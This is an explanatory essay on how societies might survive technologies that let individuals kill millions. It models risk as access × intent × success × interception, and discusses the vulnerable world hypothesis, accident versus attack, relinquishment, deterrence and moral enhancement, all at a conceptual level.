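# Institutions, individual restraint and technical prevention as safeguards against catastrophic technologies

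## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Catastrophic technologies are tools, materials or techniques that people can use to kill millions of others. Nuclear weapons are the established example. As far as anyone knows, only governments have ever held them, and most of the thinking about how to survive them concerns governments. A different problem arises if a tool that powerful becomes available to a great many private individuals. Almost none of them would want to use it to kill, but in a world of eight billion, one person in a million is 8,000 people.

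*Consequences of increased ability to kill*, an online essay, begins by observing that one person can now kill a few dozen to a few hundred others, and that new discoveries will most likely raise the number until anybody could kill millions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of artificial intelligence, gives rough figures for the number of victims: five for someone with a rock in the Stone Age, 100 for someone with a bomb a few hundred years ago, 250,000 for a nuclear weapon in 1945, and almost five billion for a nuclear winter today. The nuclear figures don't fit the series well, because nobody in 1945 could own an atomic bomb; it took a state to build one and an air force to deliver it. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing how much harm a tool can do from how many people can get hold of it.

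Writers hold four views about what survival would depend on once such tools exist. The first is that catastrophe follows once the capability has spread far enough, so the spread itself must be stopped. The second is that people who could do great harm can learn not to, or already have reason not to. The third is that only institutions strong enough to watch and intervene can deal with the few who will not restrain themselves. The fourth is that technical designs and defences will block the harm or absorb it. Many writers combine these views.

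An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. *Civilizational devastation* is a lower bar. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He uses the lower bar because a disaster need not wipe out humanity to justify drastic steps against it. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people, so a weapon that kills a million people per use would have to be used 1,200 times to reach that death toll. Bostrom's concern is that enough people would use such a weapon if it were easy enough to make.

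*Individual control* means that one person can possess a tool and use it without permission or monitoring. *Individual restraint* means that people who could cause great harm choose not to, because of conscience, norms, self-interest or fear. *Technical prevention* covers devices, designs or defences that make the harm impossible, harder to cause or less severe.

### Four factors

A simple formula shows where the four views part company:

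**expected catastrophes a year = N × p × s × (1 − d)**

N is the number of people with access to the tool, and p is the chance that any one of them, in a given year, tries to cause a catastrophe or accidentally starts something that could become one. The third factor, s, is the chance that the attempt or accident leads to catastrophe if nothing interferes, and d is the chance that somebody or something stops or contains it.

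Those who fear the spread of capability want to keep N small. The case for individual restraint rests on lowering p. Institutions mostly raise d by catching attempts before they succeed, although the threat of punishment also affects p. Technical prevention lowers s when a design makes the tool hard to misuse, and raises d when, for example, a vaccine contains an outbreak that has already begun.

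Licensing and surveillance act on different factors. Licensing lowers N. For example, N. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being allowed to buy a synthesis machine. Surveillance raises d without restricting access to the tool. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold cut in N improves safety exactly as much as a tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through. Which of the two is cheaper, or possible at all, depends on the technology.

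Suppose everyone alive has access, so N is 8 billion, and p is one in a million. That gives 8,000 attempts a year, or about 22 a day. For the expected number of catastrophes to be no more than one a century, or 0.01 a year, s × (1 − d) can be at most 0.01 ÷ 8,000, which is 1.25 in a million. Even if nine in ten attempts failed through the attacker's own incompetence, police and defences together would have to stop all but one in 80,000 of the rest, a rate no police force has achieved against any crime.

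If only 1,000 licensed users have the tool and p is unchanged, the expected number of attempts falls to one in a thousand years. Even if every attempt succeeds, that is a tenth of the rate the target allows, so the target is met without any interception.

The contrast is the best short argument for controlling access, but it rests on generous assumptions. N in the formula is the number of people who can get the tool, legally or not. If one person in 100,000 obtained it without a licence, N would be about 81,000 and the expected number would rise to roughly eight a century. People who obtain the tool illegally probably also have a higher p than the average citizen, which would raise the number further. Licensing works as the example suggests only where the tool depends on something scarce that a regulator can guard.

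Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. That is a share of the population, whereas the one in a million used for p is a yearly rate. If one in a million people belong to the residual and each makes a single attempt in fifty years, p is one in 50 million and the world faces 160 attempts a year instead of 8,000. The required s × (1 − d) then loosens to about 62 in a million, which is still very demanding. The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from how one reads Bostrom's guess, and nobody has measured the actual size of the residual.

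Even a target of one catastrophe a century would be unsafe. If catastrophes occur independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in any given century is about 63 per cent. An average rate might be a tolerable measure for disasters that humanity could survive, but extinction can happen only once, so all that matters is the probability that it happens at all.

A related published model estimates survival times instead. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplies the number of people or states able to end civilization by the yearly chance that each of them does so. If they act independently, both numbers stay constant, and the first use ends civilization, the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by that product. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applies the model to 3,000 molecular biologists who know how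 to collapse civilization. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, the median survival time is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years.

To gauge how many such people there might be, Sotos's earlier paper counted people who had published scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" over eight years. Almost 180,000 had published five or more. These people have general competence in the field, but Sotos says that far fewer actually engineer organisms. His model has no separate s or d. It counts only people who could complete the whole project against whatever defences exist, so a good vaccine lowers the number of capable people. Three thousand people who meet that definition are therefore much more dangerous than 3,000 people with access to a laboratory.

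### Attack and accident

So far p has included both people who mean harm and people who make mistakes. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, calls these terror and error, and argues that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. Most terrorists and nearly all states have aims that require the world to survive, so wanting to kill everyone is unusual, whereas anyone can make a mistake.

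Torres's "doomsday button" example shows that catastrophe can be almost certain without any malice if enough people have the means to cause it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a planet of ten billion people on which only 500 have access to a button that causes total destruction. Each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid doing so for a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one press is about 99 per cent. Halving everybody's error rate would reduce the expected number of presses in a decade from 5 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one would still be 92 per cent. To bring the expected number down to one a century, each person with access would have to be fifty times more careful than Torres supposes.

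One per cent a decade is about one in 1,000 a year. Data from American laboratories provide a rough check on whether that figure is fair for trained people with official permission. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 US workers had approved access to the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins in 2010, and that the Centers for Disease Control received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, 11 of which involved an infected worker. If the workforce was about that size throughout, there was one release report for every 117 worker-years and one infection for every 6,800. Torres's number falls between these two rates. Training does not remove the problem. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory incidents from 2000 to 2021, of which 69.3 per cent involved procedural errors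 by staff.

At these rates, restricting access to 1,000 licensed users still helps a great deal, but it is no longer enough by itself. If p is the infection rate, about 150 in a million, then 1,000 users produce some 15 infections a century, and s × (1 − d) has to be below about one in fifteen.

None of the 11 infections killed anyone or spread to another person. This is only partly reassuring, because many of the regulated agents, including anthrax, hardly spread between people, and 11 cases are few. If each infection had a one-in-ten chance of spreading, there would still be almost a one-in-three chance that none of the 11 would spread. Infections did get out elsewhere. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists outbreaks of SARS associated with laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. It also notes that a risk that is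 low for one facility in one year becomes much higher across many facilities and many years, which the formula represents with N and time.

Accidents are far more frequent than attacks, but each attack is more dangerous. An attacker chooses the agent, the place and the moment, while an accident releases whatever was being handled, so s is higher for attacks. An attacker also hides what he has done, while a worker who has pricked a finger has good reason to report it, so d is lower for attacks. It is cleaner to apply the formula separately to attacks and accidents, then add the results. With an accident rate of 150 in a million and an attack rate of one in a million, the two contribute equally to the total if an attack is 150 times as likely as an accident to end in catastrophe.

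The consultancy Gryphon Scientific judged accidents and deliberate misuse to be about equally serious risks in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens. It put the yearly chance of an accident in that research causing a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this figure to include misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year worldwide. The top of that range is close to one pandemic a century and the bottom is fifty times lower, which shows how uncertain these factors are. The estimate covers only professional laboratories. Torres's claim that accidents could be a greater danger than terrorism concerns a future in which hobbyists have the same tools, and the accident rate would presumably be higher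 then.

The distinction between attacks and accidents matters for the view that relies on restraint. Torres compares a world of peaceable people, nearly all of whom have access to world-destroying weapons, with a world of psychopaths in which a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. Counting only access, the peaceable world is about four times as dangerous, but it becomes the safer one if its people are less than a quarter as likely to use the weapons they have. Torres sees no apparent connection, however, between moral character and avoiding mistakes, so a population of saints would eliminate the attack part of p without changing the accident part.

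Some cases fit neither heading well. A doomsday cult preparing for its chosen day might let its pathogen escape early, which Torres counts as an accident by malicious people. Conversely, someone may act deliberately but with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only for the common good and can each take some far-reaching step alone. If each acts on personal judgment, the step will happen more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overrates its benefits. The more people have access, the further the most optimistic of them is likely to be from the truth. The chance that at least one person acts rises with N, even if everyone means well and no individual's p changes.

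### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single p, which is an average over very different people. Averaging does not change the expected total, since one person with three times the usual p counts the same as three ordinary people, but it hides which people pose the danger. Sotos points out that a single capable person who is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero, however well everybody else behaves.

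Attempts are also not independent. This does not affect the expected number of catastrophes, but it can greatly change the probability of at least one. If all 500 of Torres's buttons shared one faulty component, so that they went off together or not at all, the expected number of presses in a decade would still be five, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Defences can also fail together. For example, a vaccine that does not work against one release of a pathogen will not work against any other release of it.

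A first attack would change p for the people who come after it. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city by an easy method, the idea would be in everyone's mind. The closest evidence comes from shootings. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a contagion model to American data and found that a mass killing with firearms raises the chance of another for about 13 days, and that each incident incites at least 0.30 new ones. If the copies inspire copies in turn, every ten original incidents become about fourteen. Other researchers do not find the effect. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites a study by Lankford and Tomek that used a different definition and model and found no clustering beyond chance. It also describes work by Fox and colleagues in which news coverage had little detectable short-term effect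 on later shootings. Even if the contagion is real, 13 days is little time to prepare anything more complicated than a shooting. A first catastrophe would surely raise d as well, since governments would quickly take measures that nobody would have accepted before it.

The largest omission is governments. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts the number of actors able to end civilization at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If every launch succeeds and nothing stops it, a limit of one catastrophe a century allows each leader a yearly p of one in 200. Bostrom notes that a leader with ordinary motives might strike first if the alternative seemed to be waiting for the other side's missiles, so p depends more on the strategic situation than on anyone's character, and has little to do with an apocalyptic residual. Governments contribute to d by stopping their citizens, but they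 also count toward N, and there is no police force above a nuclear power to stop it.

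## The view that catastrophe follows from the spread of capability

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, gives the most compact argument that free people with advanced technology will eventually destroy themselves. Huemer had until recently seen no very strong argument against libertarianism. This one worried him enough that he asked his readers to find a good answer to it. It runs roughly as follows:

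1. As technology advances it becomes more potent, so its users can produce larger effects.
2. It becomes more efficient, so a given effect costs less money, time, effort and expertise.
3. It stays open to misuse, because whatever can do great good can also do great harm.
4. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
5. People are diverse, so among eight billion of them at least one will want to.
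6. Soon after that day comes, somebody will do it.

The first three steps generalize from history. Jet aircraft carry many people a long way quickly and cheaply because they harness a great deal of energy, and the attackers of 11 September 2001 used that energy to attack buildings. Huemer imagines a future device for genetic engineering that ordinary people can afford and a novice can operate. One owner might design a cute, long-lived kitten, and another a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS.

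The fifth step does not require a dark view of human nature. Huemer thinks some people would destroy the world today if they could. When a reader suggested that upbringing might train such wishes out of people, he answered that evolution shaped humans to survive and culture teaches them not to kill, yet suicide and murder persist. Both are rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each destroy all the others. The formula in the previous section supports his answer. If everyone has access, every attempt succeeds and nothing stops it, a limit of one catastrophe a century requires p to be about one in 800 billion a year. Probably no moral teaching or threat of punishment has ever worked that well.

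The remaining step, the fourth, is a forecast about technology that nobody has seen. Twenty years earlier, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had given a reason to believe it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century took large-scale activities to produce, and that nuclear weapons also took rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

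Joy also pointed out that an organism or a tiny robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Doing a thousand times as much damage with bombs takes roughly a thousand times as many bombs, but the maker of a contagious germ only has to release it. Joy thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

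In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees imagines millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, where one irrational act, or even one mistake, would be enough to kill everyone (quoted in Kallenborn and Ackerman, *Existential Terrorism*, 2023). Like Torres in his example of the buttons, Rees includes accidents, so his version of the argument would hold even if nobody wanted to destroy anything.

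### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

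Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes" describes what drawing one might be like. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

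Szilard could have persuaded few colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. The American government might have closed every university physics department, but the excluded physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too ruined for anyone to build another bomb.

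The obstacle to building a real nuclear bomb is the material, not the energy. Nielsen (2023) estimates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a kiloton's worth of energy would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nothing known in 1933 guaranteed that such an obstacle would exist.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalizes from this example. It holds that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three parts:

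- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varied motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

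Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization would not necessarily be doomed, since people could stop developing technology or change one of the three conditions. Huemer makes a stronger claim than Bostrom, because he expects the dangerous technology to arrive if progress continues as before.

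Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and the spread of capability is the cause of only one.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use destructive power | "Safe first strike": whichever side launches its missiles first survives almost unharmed |
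| 2b | A great many actors gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the temperature rises by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm trigger it by bad luck | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

Worse global warming also involves many people, but none of them could do serious harm alone, and ordinary motives such as saving money are enough to cause the disaster. A safe first strike needs only two governments, and a hidden risk needs only one laboratory. Bostrom illustrates how experts can miss such a risk with the American "Castle Bravo" nuclear test of 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Even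 strict limits on access to dangerous tools would do little about any of these three types.

Type-1 vulnerabilities cover a range of cases, because a less destructive technology can still devastate civilization if it is easier to use. Bostrom compares two scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. He thinks the first scenario might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape. He thinks the second would, and expects civilization to fall within a few years.

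If each bomb killed 100,000 people, a high estimate for so small a device, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take about 12,000 bombs, or a year's work by 60,000 people. Economic collapse might cross Bostrom's threshold sooner, but the bomb-makers would still need a large movement, whereas the pathogen's makers need only five people. If one person could make a bomb in an afternoon, no movement would be necessary, because hundreds of unconnected people would each destroy a city for their own reasons.

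### How long a civilization would last

Sotos derives his median survival times from a formula for the chance that a civilization survives for y years:

**C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)**

E is the number of people or states able to end civilization, and P is the probability that any given one of them does so in a given year. The probability that one of them does not is 1 − P. Civilization survives only if none of them ends it in any year, so the formula multiplies these probabilities together, which gives the exponent.

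Sotos applies it to future hospitals. If doctors come to treat cancer with viruses tailored to each patient, the world might employ a million people to engineer viruses. If a technique then allowed each of them to end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, E × P would be 0.001. The chance of catastrophe would be about 1 per cent within ten years, nearly 10 per cent within a century and 50 per cent within some 700 years. Sotos doubts that P could be so low, given human nature. If the number of capable people also grew by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

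Sotos also describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which an attack kills half the population on average rather than ending civilization outright. Cooper began with ten billion people, gave each a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing such an agent, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. At the start, that rate means a thousand attacks a year, so the population would presumably collapse almost at once, which would devastate civilization by Bostrom's threshold. The survivors would presumably last for thousands of years because so few potential attackers remained.

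In Sotos's formula, civilization is certain to end eventually, but only because he keeps E and P fixed. Any constant risk above zero has that effect. If the risk instead began at 1 per cent a year and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 82 per cent. Sotos replies that a long period of danger can consist of many short ones. If there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger can last a million years. That is possible, but only if somebody always has a new attack ready when the defence against the old one arrives.

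### Objections to the premises

The fourth step of Huemer's argument assumes that nature contains a cheap way to destroy everything. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls such methods "recipes for ruin", meaning that they are simple, easily executed, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He proposes a Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists.

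In a friendly world, technology as a whole could keep becoming more potent and more efficient without ever producing a weapon that is both immensely destructive and easy for anybody to make. The history of nuclear weapons is at least consistent with this. They are far more powerful than anything before them, and eight decades of progress have not put them within a private person's reach. Huemer calls the arrival of a cheap doomsday device the "logical extension" of present trends. This is too strong, because trends can stop, and a trend in the average technology need not hold for the most destructive one.

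Nielsen implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life but now has doubts. To show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, he describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium, each grain covered in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, and the fire would sustain itself and spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety when the danger depends on knowledge people do not yet have.

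The same example undermines the argument that anything easy to make would already have arisen by chance. Matter combines at random in nature, but there are so many possible combinations that billions of years cover only a minute fraction of them. A person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

Nobody can settle the question by experiment. Building a recipe for ruin would refute the belief that none exists, but it would not show that civilization was almost certain to use it. The two hypotheses are also not exact opposites. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, which begins at 15 per cent of humanity dead, while Nielsen's friendly world excludes only the near-inevitable end of civilization. If technology were almost certain to kill a third of humanity but very unlikely to kill the rest, both hypotheses would be true.

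A commenter on *Consequences of increased ability to kill* makes a different objection to the fourth step. The commenter argues that people who fear the future attacker imagine one person with advanced technology in a world that otherwise looks like today's. Spartacus could have conquered Rome with a tank, but only because the legionaries had nothing that could pierce its armour. By the time one person can steer an asteroid towards Earth, another person, a company or a government will be able to steer it away.

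As the objection shows, "able to destroy everything" can mean able to overcome either today's defences or the defences of the time. Growing potency supports the first meaning, but Huemer's conclusion depends on the second. Someone else in the discussion replied that technology has often favoured the attacker. The invention of nuclear weapons brought no defence against them, so states have had to rely on the threat of retaliation, which does little to deter someone who is willing to die.

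That reply shows that defences don't arrive automatically, but not that attackers will stay ahead. Another commenter suggested measuring this by comparing the skilled hours needed to create a pathogen with those needed to design a vaccine against it, but nobody in the discussion had the figures. Huemer's side has an advantage, since a single undefended recipe at a single moment would be enough to prove him right.

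One of Huemer's readers suggested that the share of humanity one person can kill need not rise. A prehistoric killer could murder a few members of a small tribe, and a modern terrorist can kill thousands out of billions. By the time somebody can destroy a planet, people may live on several. Huemer answered that humanity looks much closer to planet-destroying technology than to permanent settlements elsewhere. That seems right, although settlement is only one way a society could become harder to destroy.

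Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Huemer's fifth step. They think it almost certain that at least a handful among eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity, but they doubt that such people will have the means. Several terrorist groups and other violent non-state actors have wanted to cause existential harm, but their capabilities have fallen far short. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of success extremely low in the near to medium term. Terrorists who stole or built nuclear weapons could not plausibly get enough of them. Of existing weapons, only biological ones might be sufficient, and experts disagree about how much the remaining technical obstacles protect us.

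Kallenborn and Ackerman also find some reassurance in the need for collaborators. An individual may come to want the end of the world through mental illness, trauma or a private system of beliefs. But at present a group has a much better chance of causing it than one person does, and in most cases all its members would have to share the aim. They would need an ideology that people can teach to one another. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three plausible: that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, that nature would be better off without humans, and that ending all human life would be kind because it would end suffering. They know of no group that has explicitly adopted the last. If they are right, the relevant number today is how many capable groups could form around such a belief, which must be far smaller than the number of individuals who want destruction.

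None of this refutes Huemer, who is talking about what will happen eventually. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves describe how biotechnology requires less and less skill to use. In 2017 a fairly small company synthesized horsepox, a virus that is harmless to humans but related to smallpox. As the necessary team shrinks, the need for a shared ideology protects us less, and it would not protect us at all from a technology that one person could use alone. Their evidence does support the view that the fourth step has not happened yet and may not be close, which leaves time to prepare.

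Kallenborn and Ackerman identify another problem with relying on restricted access, which is that a terrorist need not own a catastrophic weapon to cause a catastrophe. He might fool a state's early-warning system into reporting a missile attack and so provoke a nuclear war, or sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid. They think such plans would work only in very unusual circumstances, but licensing people who handle pathogens would not screen those who could try them.

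The astronomer Ćirković criticizes the fifth step in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warning against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of it, so politics could make it larger or smaller. Shrinking the residual would not eliminate it, however, so Huemer's argument would still hold for a technology that needs only one user.

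### Giving up dangerous technology

If the spread of capability is the danger, the obvious remedy is never to create the capability. According to *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, considered these technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

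Bostrom thinks giving up technological development in general is hopeless. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so stopping its development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. If that succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks some lines of research should be given up. One is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make weapons material easier to produce. A slight fall in the price of nuclear energy would hardly make up for that. He would also have people avoid work on biological weapons and on forms of geoengineering that would let a random individual alter the climate, and think carefully before speeding up technologies such as DNA synthesis machines.

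This advice holds even if Kurzweil is right that people will eventually develop everything that can be developed, because a delay leaves more time to develop protection first. A new technique may also need specialized equipment and training for its first few years. While only staff at certain laboratories can use it, screening them carefully could remove much of the danger. Bostrom considers this protection temporary because he expects the technique to become easier and spread.

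Selective relinquishment requires some idea of which research is dangerous, and drawing balls blindly from an urn provides none. Ćirković therefore rejects the urn as a model of real technology. Engineers develop things in steps from what already exists, so he believes that researchers could map the possible technologies, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. A mechanic can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom partly meets this point by suggesting that we imagine balls with different textures, which give a clue to their colour. But mechanics learn from having seen many cars break down, and nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. In the 1940s even Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

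A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. The missing ingredient was plutonium, and its absence is the best evidence for controlling materials as well as knowledge.

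Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover whatever one group conceals. Controlling materials works well when a weapon depends on something scarce, but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries in "easy nukes". Huemer adds that targeted restrictions have worked so far because few technologies could kill millions. If there were many more, he doubts that anyone could predict every one that needs control. Both end up considering surveillance of the whole population, Huemer with evident reluctance.

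Research on mirror bacteria is one recent case of selective relinquishment. These hypothetical organisms would be built from the mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked, causing the extinction of many species. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that curiosity led researchers to pursue some of the basic elements of mirror life until many of them jointly published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. They recognized the danger before anyone had built the organism, which is what Ćirković hopes for, but they stopped voluntarily, so anyone with the same skills who disagrees with them can still continue.

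## The view that people can restrain themselves

Scientists gave up work towards mirror bacteria although no law required them to. If people reliably stopped like this, dangerous technology might spread without disaster and nobody would need to police its users. Those who favour relying on restraint disagree about where it would come from. Some look to social norms, some to the conscience of scientists, and a few would change human motives by biomedical means.

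### Norms among people who can all kill

*Consequences of increased ability to kill* argues for norms. It first considers keeping lethal technology out of people's hands, but objects that secrets leak and that the people guarding the technology would themselves need watching. It also objects that anyone able to move around the solar system and found a colony could nudge an asteroid into the Earth. The paper holds that humanity could survive some disasters only by having self-sufficient colonies, so the ability that might save the species would also let individuals kill billions.

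The alternative is to find out what stops people from wanting to kill in large numbers, which the author calls a "Friendly Human Problem". One could begin with societies where any member can kill any other at any moment, see which norms let their members get along, and encourage those norms as people acquire deadlier knowledge. The author can think of only two stable outcomes. Either everybody dies, or everybody with such power takes great care never to be the first to use force.

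Libertarians call the rule against using force first the non-aggression principle. Game theorists have a similar strategy for repeated games, *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The author wonders whether a more forgiving version would work better, since people who mean no harm sometimes make mistakes. The author also admits to being somewhat suspicious of the argument because its conclusion is so close to the author's existing politics.

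Tit-for-tat keeps the peace only if somebody survives the first attack, knows who attacked and can hit back. These conditions usually hold among neighbours with guns, because a murderer leaves behind witnesses and the victim's relatives. They don't hold for a weapon that kills everyone, and they may not hold for a pathogen whose maker nobody can identify. So the societies the author proposes to study would teach us little about the weapons that matter most.

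People's norms would not be strong enough either. Almost any adult today can kill another person, and about six in every 100,000 people die by homicide each year. Few murderers would want to kill everybody, so that rate does not carry over directly to people who could each destroy the world. But it is tens of millions of times higher than the one in 800 billion that Huemer's argument would require of them.

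### Whom a threat can deter

A threat of punishment deters someone when the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what he hopes to gain. Governments can raise the penalty or the chance of capture. But for a person who intends to die, or does not care whether he does, the penalty is close to nothing, so raising the chance of capture adds little deterrence. Bostrom therefore thinks deterrence would be inadequate against the apocalyptic residual even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

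Torres considers how many such people there are by asking who would press a button that caused human extinction. That person would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else dead. States and most terrorists do not fit this description, because their aims require the world to survive. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group that he expects to outlive him. These actors are deterred even without a police force, because the weapon would destroy what they value.

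Torres worries more about people with private grievances, whom he thinks may be the most numerous type. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people and then themselves. They had also placed propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to go off. Torres finds it plausible that they would have pressed a doomsday button. In 2004, Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a zoning dispute with his town, armoured a bulldozer, spent two hours knocking down buildings and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents believed he had tried to avoid hurting people. Someone like Heemeyer who had a grudge against civilization might try to wreck it without wanting anyone to die.

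Torres's test is also too strict for disasters short of extinction. A person who kills 15 per cent of humanity can hope to survive. A state could vaccinate its own people before releasing a pathogen, and an extortionist could threaten to destroy cities for money. Threats of punishment could deter some of these people, but the risk of dying from their own weapon would no longer do so.

### Changing people's motives

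If threats cannot deter the people who matter, one could try to change what they want. In *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2012) argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near them and about the near future, feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause, and feel hardly more sympathy as the number of victims grows. These traits did limited damage when no one person could do much harm. Persson and Savulescu also argue that harming is generally much easier than helping. For example, a driver can kill several strangers at almost any time but rarely has the chance to save as many.

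Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral education has worked too slowly, and that scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call this *moral enhancement*. They do not claim that an effective treatment exists. One candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, which early experiments linked to trust. Other experiments suggested that it makes people favour their own group over outsiders, which is not the change Persson and Savulescu want. Later researchers have struggled to reproduce many of its reported effects.

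The philosopher John Harris objected that such treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong, without which there is no virtue in doing right. This seems a weak reply if the alternative is extinction. A more serious, practical problem is that the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer for it. Persson and Savulescu recognized this in an earlier paper and suggested that safe moral enhancement, if ever developed, should be compulsory. Enforcing that would mean finding and treating everyone, including people in hiding, which would require an institution at least as powerful as the police that the treatment was supposed to replace.

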